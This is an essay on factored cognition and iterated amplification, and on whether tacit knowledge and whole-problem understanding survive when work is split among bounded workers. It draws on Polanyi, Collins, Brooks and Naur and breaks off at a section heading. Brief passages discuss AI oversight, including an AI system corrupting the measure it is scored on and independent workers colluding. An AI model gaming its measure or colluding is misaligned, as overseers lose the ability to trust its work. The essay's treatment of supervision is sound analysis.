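# Tacit Knowledge and Whole-Problem Understanding When Work Is Split Among Workers Who Each See Only a Part

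## Large problems split among workers who each see only a part

Factored cognition means solving a hard thinking task by splitting it into small, mostly self-contained tasks for workers who do not know the larger aim. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research non-profit that studied the idea with AI safety in mind, introduces it with a thought experiment. Someone has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question from a field of physics they have never heard of, "What does a field theory look like in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken?" They probably won't learn enough in that time to give a good answer. Now suppose they can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who are as able and motivated as they are and have the same fifteen minutes, and that the answers come back immediately. Suppose each copy can also call on 100 copies of its own.

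Two levels of delegation give 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of work, more than a full-time job takes in a year. A third level gives over a million workers and some 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work. Yet no worker has thought about supersymmetry for longer than a quarter of an hour. A physicist who had spent a year on it would remember which approaches failed and have a feel for which ones look promising. It is an open question whether a century of work split into quarter-hours can match what that physicist gains in a year.

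A bounded worker is a person or AI system that works for a short time, sees a small part of a problem and keeps no memory afterwards. The interface is everything that passes between two workers: the brief, the answer, and any notes or files. A handover happens when one worker stops and another continues from what the first left behind, as in the relay experiments of Ought (2018), which gave each person a strict limit of around ten minutes. Nurses coming on shift and subcontractors working from a drawing face milder versions of these limits, since they keep their memories and can usually call someone with questions.

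Ought's talk, also called *Factored Cognition* (2018), describes the working arrangement in detail. Each worker opens a workspace that holds one question. The worker can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions, which go to other workers in other workspaces. A budget limits how far the tree of sub-questions can grow. Nothing else enters or leaves a workspace, so no one can build up unrecorded understanding over the days. Workers can also pass pointers, which are references to large objects, so one can ask why a character in a novel crashed a car without pasting the novel into the question. The group can therefore handle very large material even though each member reads little of it.

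The talk also narrows the dispute a good deal by pointing out that such a tree can run any algorithm, just as many simple steps can make up any computer program. If it fails on a problem, that is because the short tasks together could not come up with the right program.

### Humans consulting HCH, and iterated amplification

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an endless version of the tree. A person has a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates what that same person would do if asked the question. The imitated person has the machine too, and so can consult another imitation, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offered it as a precise stand-in for a person's enlightened judgment, roughly what they would conclude with all the help they could use, though he called it a "pretty problematic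 model". Nobody can build an endless tree, but the idealisation is still useful because every worker in it is an ordinary person with ordinary limits, so anything the whole achieves beyond those limits has to come through questions and answers.

Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for getting the benefit of a large tree without running one. A person takes a question, writes some sub-questions, collects answers from several copies of an AI system and combines them into a final answer. The system then trains on the question and the final answer until it can produce answers of that quality on its own. The person repeats the process with copies of the improved system, which can take harder sub-questions. The copies answer at random at the start, so the person does everything, but later the person mostly coordinates. OpenAI, where Christiano worked at the time, described the process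 for general readers as building up a training signal from small tasks to composite ones.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried this on five toy problems. In one, the system sees a fixed shuffle of 64 items and must find where an item lands after many repetitions. The question of where it lands after 32 shuffles can be split into where it is after 16 and where an item starting from that place lands after 16 more. The system learned the five tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and the researchers say their experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real problems. To argue that people can, they rely on an analogy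 with human organisations, which often outperform individuals.

The proposal does not require the copies to work together efficiently. If ten of them do ten per cent better than one, the system still has something to learn from. The trained system also need not keep working in pieces. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may learn to treat a problem as a whole, and they concede that solving the parts separately can be much less efficient. A view of the whole problem may therefore form inside the trained network, which would recover some of the capability but make the reasoning harder to inspect. Ought's later notes on *Factored Cognition* acknowledge that the trained network reproduces what the tree would have answered without showing the steps, and that its overseers would need some other way to verify that it does so faithfully.

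### Why anyone would want to work this way

One reason to split a large problem is that people can check short, readable tasks. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts supervising outcomes with supervising process. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before anyone had seen it work, because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them. When a policy takes thirty years to show its effects, no one can wait for the outcome before correcting the adviser. Even when the outcome can be measured, corrupting the measure may be easier for an AI system trained to score well on it than doing the job. If the work consists of small steps that each make sense on their own, a person can judge the steps instead.

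Some experimental evidence supports this, though it is old for the field. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had language models answer sub-questions in separate contexts, so that no answer could draw on the rest of the reasoning. The models' written reasoning became a more faithful account of how they reached their answers, but the models kept only part of the performance gain from ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

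The other reason is that many weak systems might do work for which people would fear to use one strong system. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, give the most striking demonstration. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, a little over a million. A separate call to a small language model chose each move, and the system kept drawing answers for that move until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, above one half, and competes with one wrong alternative. Then, if errors are independent, the right answer wins with probability

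p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If one vote in a thousand is wrong and a move needs a three-vote lead to win, the wrong move wins about once in a billion steps. The actual run finished without a mistake.

Meyerson and colleagues see safety benefits in this design. Overseers can confine and audit a worker with a tiny task, independent workers find it harder to collude, and small models may lack the dangerous abilities of large ones. These points seem right but incomplete. The researchers had written the same strategy for solving the puzzle into all of the million briefs beforehand. They themselves distinguish "insights" from "execution", and their experiment tested only execution.

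Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimistic AI safety plans, argues in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that no system is both weak enough to be safe in itself and able to prevent others from building an AI that destroys the world. In his view, a plan that looks safe because its system is weak will therefore either fail to stop them or turn out to need a system that is hard to align.

### Knowledge that does not fit in a brief

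Explicit knowledge is what has been set down in words, symbols or diagrams that a stranger can use. Tacit knowledge is what a person or system uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. A baker can write down the weight of the flour and the oven temperature for a stranger to follow. But the baker judges by touch when the dough has been kneaded enough, and the instruction "knead until elastic" mostly helps people who have felt elastic dough before.

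Ought saw early that this could be a problem. Its 2018 talk describes an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook as a particularly hard case. By that point, an ordinary reader has solved dozens of easier exercises and built up concepts and hunches from them. A team whose members each have fifteen minutes must replace those concepts and hunches with something written, and the speaker was not sure how. Another test case was a puzzle that someone gives up on at night and solves in the shower the next morning.

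Whole-problem understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a problem affect each other, good enough to see when a change in one part helps or breaks another. It is different from tacit knowledge, though the two are easy to confuse. The baker's touch is tacit but concerns only one small part of running a bakery, while an understanding of the whole can be entirely explicit. Christiano and colleagues use the example of judging a design for a public transit system, with separate workers estimating costs, likely use and risks. Suppose the worker on costs recommends dropping a station, and the forecast of passenger numbers depended on people changing trains there. Each worker could explain their own part in plain words, but someone has to read both reports to notice that dropping the station undermines the forecast.

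### Finding, checking and understanding

Arguments about divided work often confuse whether the group can find the answer, whether it can know the answer is right, and whether anyone understands it. A team that tries every combination on a four-digit padlock will find the right one, and will know it is right because the lock opens, without learning anything about locks.

Mathematics now shows the same separation on a larger scale. In a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao distinguished generating a proof from verifying it, explaining it, publishing it and "canonicalization", meaning its absorption into what later generations learn. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), he judged AI already strong at generation and improving quickly at verification, with people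 still needed for the rest. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, sets this view beside mathematician Timothy Gowers's emphasis on the insight and communication that make a correct solution intelligible. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Akshay Venkatesh worries that mathematicians may lose the direct experience of understanding.

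Even "finding" covers two different achievements, posing a problem well and solving it. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities* points to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which depended on noticing that a clerk's mechanical rule-following could be treated as a mathematical object. Tao's stages begin after that kind of insight. A group of workers who each see only a part might be excellent at solving well-posed problems but poor at posing them.

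Understanding matters more for safety when nothing else can check the work. When a program can verify the answer, as with a formal proof, a group can be sure of a result that none of its members understands. For a transit system or a thirty-year policy, where no such program exists, the only check available may be a person who understands how the parts fit together.

### Four views

Some hold that part of what skilled people know is lost when they write it down, and that a longer brief will not recover it. Others hold that a breakthrough needs one mind holding the whole problem, because the decisive step joins things that no brief had put side by side. A more hopeful view is that written notes can replace one person's memory, so that a chain of short-lived workers can carry on a long train of thought. Still others argue that nobody needs a full view if workers have shared formal languages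 and good modules, which are parts with stated interfaces that people can build or change without knowing the inside of the others. Tao leans this way in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, where he suggests that AI and formal verification could allow a specialisation that mathematics has never had, provided that the checking is strict enough.

These positions overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. Someone who favors modules can accept that skill is hard to write down, because the skill can stay with the people who build the module and only their product has to be passed on. Someone who favors notes can accept that a breakthrough requires one person to understand the whole problem, as long as a newcomer can gain that understanding by reading the notes. The main disagreement between those who emphasize notes and those who emphasize tacit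 knowledge is whether a reader can recover what the writer knew or only what the writer managed to put into words.

Advocates of modules and of a single mind disagree about who should decide how to divide a problem. Meyerson and colleagues took the steps of their puzzle as given and left finding good decompositions as an open problem. Ought would delegate the decomposition to the tree of workers too. A worker first asks what approach to take, and only then asks others to carry it out. This works if workers can find a good way to divide the problem through a series of short looks at it. If that takes long familiarity with the whole problem, an added layer of workers with fifteen minutes each will face the same difficulty.

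## The view that some knowledge is lost when it is written down

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave this view its classic form in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His best-known line, "we can know more than we can tell", is from the later book. He meant it as a claim about how attention works, not as a complaint that experts explain themselves badly. If he was right, experts will leave something out of a brief however long they make it.

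### Polanyi on clues and wholes

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, distinguishes focal from subsidiary awareness. Someone who recognises a friend has focal awareness of the face, which they attend to, and subsidiary awareness of the set of the eyes, the line of the jaw and many other features, which they rely on without attending to. In Polanyi's phrase, they attend from the clues to the face. Most people cannot list the clues, and a list would not help a stranger much. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, mentions that the British police kept slides of 550 facial features from which a witness could put together a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others.

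Polanyi argues that we can't simply look at the clues and write them down, because a clue stops working as a clue once it becomes the object of attention. A pianist who concentrates on their fingers may seize up. If someone repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, its meaning fades. He grants that analysis can help, since studies of movement identify some of the motions in a skill and trainers can use them. But the learner still has to discover the knack of coordinating them.

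He found experimental support in work by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but could not say which syllables signaled it. This shows that people can learn something they cannot tell, but not that nobody can tell it, since the experimenters knew which syllables came with a shock and could have written them down.

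The bicycle is a harder case. A rider who starts to fall has to steer into the fall, and Polanyi gives the rule for how sharply:

r ∝ v² / α

Here r is the radius of the curve, v the speed and α the angle of imbalance, so at twice the speed the curve should have four times the radius. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule. A longer brief might help with a problem like the syllables, where the person who had the knowledge could not state it, but it is hard to see how it would help with one like the bicycle, where the rule has been stated and the reader cannot use it.

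Polanyi thought that scientific discovery works like perception. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in a lung X-ray, and a scientist nearing a discovery vaguely senses that certain facts belong together before being able to say how. If so, the early part of an inquiry is the part least suited to written exchange, because the worker would have to pass on a hunch without the reasons for it. The computer scientist Peter Naur later argued something similar about programmers and their programs. Polanyi gives little evidence that discovery works like perception. He asserts that the transition from one to the other is unbroken, and mostly relies on the reader finding the comparison apt.

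Polanyi's remedy was apprenticeship. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge*, collected in Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, he writes that an apprentice who watches a master picks up even rules "not explicitly known to the master himself". He answers the objection that teachers do put skills into words by saying that their words leave a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort. This seems right, but it concedes a good deal, because if an able pupil can bridge the gap, the words were enough for that pupil. The question is then how wide a gap a given reader can bridge.

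### Ryle's regress and the intellectualist reply

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a related conclusion by logic alone. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued against the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule and then applying it.

1. Suppose that acting well always requires first consulting a rule for acting well.
2. Choosing the right rule and applying it to the case at hand is itself something a person can do well or badly.
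3. By step 1, doing that well requires first consulting another rule, about how to choose and apply rules.
4. The same holds for the new rule, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could then ever begin to act well. People plainly do, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The sociologist Harry Collins, whose laboratory studies are the main evidence for this view, illustrates it with algebra in *The TEA Set* (1974). A man may remember the week in which a teacher taught him to solve equations, with rules such as "change side, change sign", but it makes no sense to name the week in which he learned to use symbols. He somehow knows that x means the same in chalk as in ink, and that it may stand for a different number in the next problem. A list that tried to include all such understandings would become more confusing as it got longer.

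Ryle's regress shows that a brief cannot contain everything its reader needs, but not that any particular thing must be left out. Instructions work because the reader already has the relevant competence, which stops the regress. In Ought's thought experiment, the workers are copies of one person, so they share every habit of interpretation that person had when copied. The difficulty would be in conveying what one copy has learned since then.

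Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. They object that the regress argument works only if people must contemplate knowledge before using it. Someone who turns a doorknob on the way out uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, usually without contemplating that fact. For Stanley and Williamson, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for oneself to ride. They add that the rider must grasp this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly in a form connected with doing it. Someone watching a cyclist may know that *that* is a way to ride and still be unable to ride.

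This addition makes the theory much less helpful than it seemed to anyone who has to write a brief. If knowing a fact amounts to know-how only for someone who grasps it in the practical way, a writer can state the fact in full and the reader may still be unable to do the task. One can therefore side with Stanley and Williamson against Ryle and still expect briefs to fail just as often. Their dispute is about what kind of knowledge a skill is, so observation is still needed to find out whether a stranger can learn the skill from a page.

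### The laser that nobody built from paper

In the early 1970s Collins studied how people learned to build the TEA laser, short for Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO2 laser. He chose it because there was a clear test of whether someone had learned to build one. In a 2021 interview he recalled that the beam of a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

In a carbon dioxide laser, an electric discharge has to put energy into the gas evenly. Above a few torr (atmospheric pressure is 760 torr), the discharge tends to collapse into an arc, a thin bright channel like a small lightning bolt. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to build up and by sending the discharge across the laser's axis, where a manageable voltage was enough. The work stayed secret until early 1970. The equipment cost only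 £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Two were government establishments: "Grimbledon", a defence laboratory, and "Whitehall". The other five were university departments: "Seawich", the Scottish "Baird", and three he called A, B and C. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come to Britain, among them Origin, another government laboratory, a university department and the laboratories of an industrial firm.

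None of the physicists Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and they had plenty to read. Most of the British ones first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A more detailed journal article followed in June, and papers citing it then appeared at about thirteen a quarter. Preprints and internal reports were also available. The physicists who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a longer period. Two of his respondents described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed.

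The best-known example comes from Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) with Collins. The energy for each pulse waits in a capacitor, a heavy component, and reaches the laser's top electrode through a lead. On a circuit diagram the lead is a line with no particular length. In the laboratory it has inductance, which means that the magnetic field around the wire opposes any change in the current. If L is the inductance and V the voltage across it, the current can rise no faster than V/L. For a capacitor of capacitance C, and ignoring resistance, the current reaches its peak after a time

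t = (π/2) √(LC).

A longer lead generally has more inductance, and ten times the inductance makes the current take about three times as long to peak. The pulse is then too slow for the laser to work. Someone with only the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode, while someone who had been to a successful laboratory built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, perhaps without knowing why it mattered.

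In the 1974 paper, the inductance that mattered was a transformer's. A physicist at Origin said that only experience had let him see that another laboratory's success depended on it, at a time when people thought it insignificant. The paper also describes written instructions that were misleading because they were too strict. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, and another laboratory found the job impossible. A British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the trouble over the electrodes took perhaps six months and £2,000.

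Some of these failures reflect guarded or careless writing, and those failures do not show that the knowledge could not be written down. Collins recalled in 2021 that the journals contained "very good information", but in 1974 he described them less favourably. The early articles were meant to do little more than claim priority, and some physicists thought them more misleading than helpful. A member of Origin told him that one publishes enough to show that one has done it but never enough for anyone else to do it. Competing laboratories also answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not volunteer what the visitors had not thought to ask. The fairest test came late, when an article appeared with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American group that set out to build from it began by telephoning its authors to check whether the tolerances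 were correct. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would turn out.

Contact didn't guarantee success either. Attempts after a visit often failed and led to more visits, because the scientists at the source laboratories didn't fully understand their own lasers. One British group, outside his sample, built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser but gave up when they couldn't get it to run.

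### Measuring the quality of sapphire

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a case with less secrecy and a longer delay. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million.

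The measurement is harder than it sounds. The experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread, pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal ringing and times the decay with a laser. Energy leaks away through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, and every leak lowers the reading. Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov came back in 1999, and after another week of work he and the group measured a Q of over 100 million.

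Collins sorts the knowledge that can pass between laboratories through such contact into five kinds. He does not ask how much a longer brief or an exchange of questions could have conveyed without a visit, but his examples allow an estimate.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Longer brief | Questions and answers | Visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the expert keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | Checkhov pumped for half as long before trial runs and accepted a poorer vacuum | Yes, if the expert is willing | Yes, if the expert is willing | Yes |
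| Mismatched salience: the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner does not know what to ask | He hung the crystal on a very short thread | Only by luck | Sometimes, if the learner describes the whole set-up | Yes |
| Ostensive: the expert can show it but not describe it | How much grease to leave on the crystal | The principle but not the amount | Roughly, after many trials | Yes |
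| Unrecognized: the expert does something important without knowing that it is important | Greasing the thread on one's own skin, which works only for some people | No | Unlikely | Often, by imitation |
| Uncognized or uncognizable: people can do it without knowing how | Speaking one's native language correctly | No | No | Only a long apprenticeship |

The kinds overlap. Collins puts the vacuum and the thread length under concealment, mismatched salience, or both, and the greasing under three kinds. He found no case of the uncognizable kind between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared a broad language of physics.

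The short thread shows how knowledge can be published and still be missed by readers. A thread vibrates at its own frequencies, and if one of them is close to the crystal's, the crystal loses energy to the thread. In a short thread these frequencies are further apart, so an accidental match is less likely. The Glasgow group had used lengths close to those planned for the real detectors. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic. The same book mentions that a fatty film, such as pork fat, matters where the thread touches the crystal, but it gives no amount, and there may be no useful way to give one. The crystal wobbles if there is too much grease, and the thread sticks and slips if there is too little. One experimenter told Collins that he could "sort of tell" whether the amount was right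 from how the band of grease looked.

The leader of the Glasgow group said that the main thing they learned was patience. They had been inclined to accept a value after a morning of runs that agreed with each other. Checkhov would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed such a result. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give the job to a bounded worker, who would run the measurement a few times, get consistent readings and report a number that was far too low. A reader could not tell that report from a correct one on a poorer crystal.

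Some of this could have been written down. Collins himself proposes that experimenters publish how hard their result was to get. In his invented example, a team needed 17 months and around 165 runs to succeed the first time, and has needed about seven runs for each new sample since. A reader with those figures would know not to give up after one morning. An Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently repeated the Russian result with a tungsten wire support, so visits were not strictly necessary either.

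### Unstated and unstatable knowledge

Collins defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or did not, set out in words and diagrams. This definition includes much that could be written in a sentence, such as "Keep the capacitor close to the electrode", once somebody knows that it matters. Collins accepts that much unrecognized knowledge is recognized as a science matures, and that manufacturers can eventually package a difficult procedure so that the user needs little skill. One British laboratory in the TEA study gave up building its own laser and bought one from a Canadian firm.

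In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins built on this concession to divide tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but have not, because of secrecy, lack of time or ignorance of what the other person needs. It includes the first four kinds in the sapphire study. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. His main example is balancing on a bicycle. He thinks riders can't balance by following Polanyi's formula only because they think too slowly. If the bicycle fell slowly enough, as it might in very weak gravity, they could. A machine can follow such a formula at ordinary speed. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and a person acquires and keeps it by living in that society. Riding in traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what drivers in that city expect of cyclists, which changes with place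 and time.

Only the collective kind, then, is impossible in principle to write down, and even that is disputed. Turner (2013), in *Understanding the Tacit*, treats the dispute as one about whether a practice exists in something above individuals or only in each person's brain and body. If it exists only in individuals, a newcomer needs only habits that fit well enough with other people's, and there may be several ways to get them. Collins wrote in 2001 that abilities such as speaking acceptable sentences in one's native language pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation, but large language models have since acquired much of that ability from text. However, they needed an enormous amount of it, and the rules of usage were never set out as instructions, so their success is little evidence that a one-page brief can convey such knowledge.

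The division also changes what the laboratory studies are evidence for. Most of the missing knowledge that held the physicists up was relational, and people could in principle have written it down, though not necessarily at the time. The laboratory whose laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, for example, could hardly have told others this while physicists generally thought that inductance insignificant. Nuclear weapons are the case in which researchers have most fully studied how much of such knowledge outsiders can rebuild later, given enough money and motive.

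### A test in psychology laboratories

Collins's cases come from physics, and from a time when journals had little room for detail. Psychologists now post protocols, videos, data and code online so that strangers can repeat their work. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 Dutch-funded attempts to repeat well-known studies, mostly in psychology. They interviewed the 16 lead researchers and about 20 others, and observed six experiments that were still running.

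Many of the researchers at first expected to follow a recipe. One thought there was no room for creativity because the work was done "by the book", but later said of the original instructions, "Every time I read it, I read something different." Another praised the original paper for its detail but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to the paper's authors. New protocols, written with openness in mind, also had gaps. The manager of a laboratory in several large joint studies regularly had to message or video-call the protocol writers to ask what they meant.

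Those gaps closed through questions and answers, without anyone moving to another laboratory. But people learned to run the sessions partly by imitation and practice. One experiment required a "strict and cold" manner to put participants under stress, and a research assistant learned it by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants to learn how it felt. A researcher teaching someone to use an eye tracker, which records where a person is looking, told her to practise on a roommate to get a feeling for it, and gave her three phone numbers in case something went wrong.

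The ethnographers began with Collins's ideas among their headings for sorting the material, so it is not very surprising that they found tacit knowledge. A bigger limitation is that psychology has no equivalent of the smoking wall to show that an experiment was done properly. When a replication fails, the new team may have lacked some unwritten skill, or the effect may never have been real. Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress. Judging whether an experiment was done properly requires knowing the right result, which only a properly done experiment can provide. Many of the teams tried to limit the arguments by registering in advance what would count as success, but that cannot show whether a skill was missing. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues therefore show that researchers needed more than the text to carry out the work, but not that missing knowledge ruined any result.

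*A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* includes a statistical analysis of a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. The project's organisers had rated beforehand how much expertise each experiment required. The repeated effects clustered heavily around zero in experiments judged to need moderate expertise or more, but not in those judged to need little or none, although the originally published effects had much the same distribution in both groups. This pattern would be expected if the written methods had failed to convey the necessary skill, even with many of the original researchers helping to design the replications. But the first results of experiments that demand expertise may also have owed more to chance, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

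## The view that a breakthrough needs one mind holding the whole problem

Even if experts could write down everything they know, a group might still miss a discovery because the facts behind it never reached the same person. People who worry about this make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that splitting a problem slows the work, which matters little if the workers are cheap AI systems. The second is that some insights will never come to a group whose members each see only a part. Such a group would be no use for hard research, however cheap it was. The third is that a group may find the answer without any of its members understanding it. That group may be very useful, but also very hard to supervise.

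### Counting the interactions between parts

If a design has n parts and any two of them may affect each other, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible interactions. Ten parts give 45 and a hundred parts give 4,950.

Suppose ten workers each see a different one of a problem's ten parts. The parts form 45 pairs, and each worker sees one part in nine of them. A worker may therefore suspect that a change will cause trouble elsewhere and can ask about it, but someone has to see both parts to confirm a clash, and nobody does. With a hundred workers and a hundred parts, each worker sees one part in 99 pairs and neither part in the other 4,851.

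The obvious remedy is to write briefs that show two parts at a time. At 15 minutes per brief, checking every pair takes about 11 hours for the ten-part design and about 1,240 hours for the hundred-part design. The larger figure is a lot for one person, but only half of what two levels of delegation supply in Ought's thought experiment. Briefs that show ten parts at a time cover 45 pairs each, so a hundred parts need at least 110 of them. These figures support only the claim that splitting the work is slow. Checking takes much longer if some problems show up only when three parts are seen together, since a hundred parts make 161,700 triples, or about twenty years of full-time work at the same rate. The worker also has to know what would count as a clash, which may depend on what the whole design is for.

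A single engineer doesn't consciously go through 4,950 pairs either. Byrnes (2021), in *Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001*, describes how he worked on engineering teams before he turned to AI safety. He sketched the algorithms, read the data sheets for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed, though he wasn't the best person at any of these jobs. He did all of them because the best answer to a problem with the laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes went away once someone realised that the team had slightly misjudged the users' needs. Byrnes accepts that ten people can design something better than any one of them could. In his experience, though, they have to keep explaining things to each other until their understandings overlap heavily, and replacing them with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of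 the time would wreck the project.

Elsewhere he suggests how one mind can hold a whole problem. People don't think of most of what they know until something reminds them of it. A programmer can get by with the imperfect rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, because seeing a file path reminds them of the exception. Someone may sit silently in a meeting until a colleague proposes an idea, then say that they tried it last week without success. He compares factored cognition to presenting a report at the meeting and then leaving the room.

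This objection is stronger than the one about the number of pairs. A brief contains what its writer thought relevant, and the most useful remark may depend on something nobody thought to ask about. The group could show every new proposal to every earlier worker, but that brings back the exhaustive search, and it only works if the earlier workers still remember what they learned. Byrnes describes himself as cautiously pessimistic about factored cognition but thinks it is worth trying.

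### Large programs and the people who understand them

Much of the evidence for this view comes from software, because programs are often too large for one person to write and small mistakes in how the parts fit together can cause serious problems. Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that the most important quality of a system is conceptual integrity, meaning that one set of design ideas runs through all of it. A user who has learned one part can then guess how the others work. Brooks thought such a design had to come from one mind, or from a few people who agree closely.

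Brooks had learned this from a decision he regretted. The architecture manager said that ten good people could write the operating system's specifications properly in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The control program manager had 150 people, who would otherwise be waiting, and said they could do it on time. The architecture manager predicted that the larger group would also be three months late and would produce something much worse. Brooks chose the larger group, and the prediction came true. He estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging.

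This is one manager's recollection, and nobody knows what the ten would have written. It is also evidence about cost and quality rather than feasibility, since the 150 did produce specifications for a system that worked. Brooks did not object to dividing labour once the design was settled. He wanted a few architects to decide what the user would see and many implementers to build it, so he could have accepted workers who each saw only a part for most of the job.

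Naur (1985) goes further in *Programming as Theory Building*, arguing that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program handles some part of the world, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, in Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them.

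His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good compiler for one language. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and arranged to get the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B sent its proposals for the extensions to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities that the existing structure already offered and that the documentation discussed at length. Instead, they added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

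Group B's compiler worked. Other programmers later took it over without help from group A. After about ten years, the compiler's original structure was still visible, but many additions had made that structure useless.

Naur lists three abilities that come with having the theory of a program and that he thinks documents cannot supply. The programmer can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, say why each part is as it is, and see how best to fit in a change. The last depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur holds that no set of rules can capture such resemblances, any more than rules can capture the likeness between two faces. He also says that a theory in someone's head has no natural division into parts, which, if true, would make it hard to split among workers.

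From this he concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it, and that reviving the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". But he then makes the weaker claim that revival is costly and likely to yield a theory that differs from the original. Evidently, then, a new team can come to understand the program in its own way. He advises a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh, which he thinks would cost no more.

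The compiler case suggests that an exchange of short messages can convey a good deal. Group A could not anticipate every mistake a reader might make, but it could explain how to correct a particular proposal once it saw it. Group B needed someone who still had the theory and could look at its proposals. A bounded worker would have forgotten the design by then. Naur complains that advocates of programming methods have never tested them in controlled experiments, but his own argument rests on two examples, both from his experience or that of people he knew. One is the compiler, and the other is a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. Its long-standing fault-finders relied on their knowledge of the system and the annotated program text, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them.

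### Companies, and organisations made of copies

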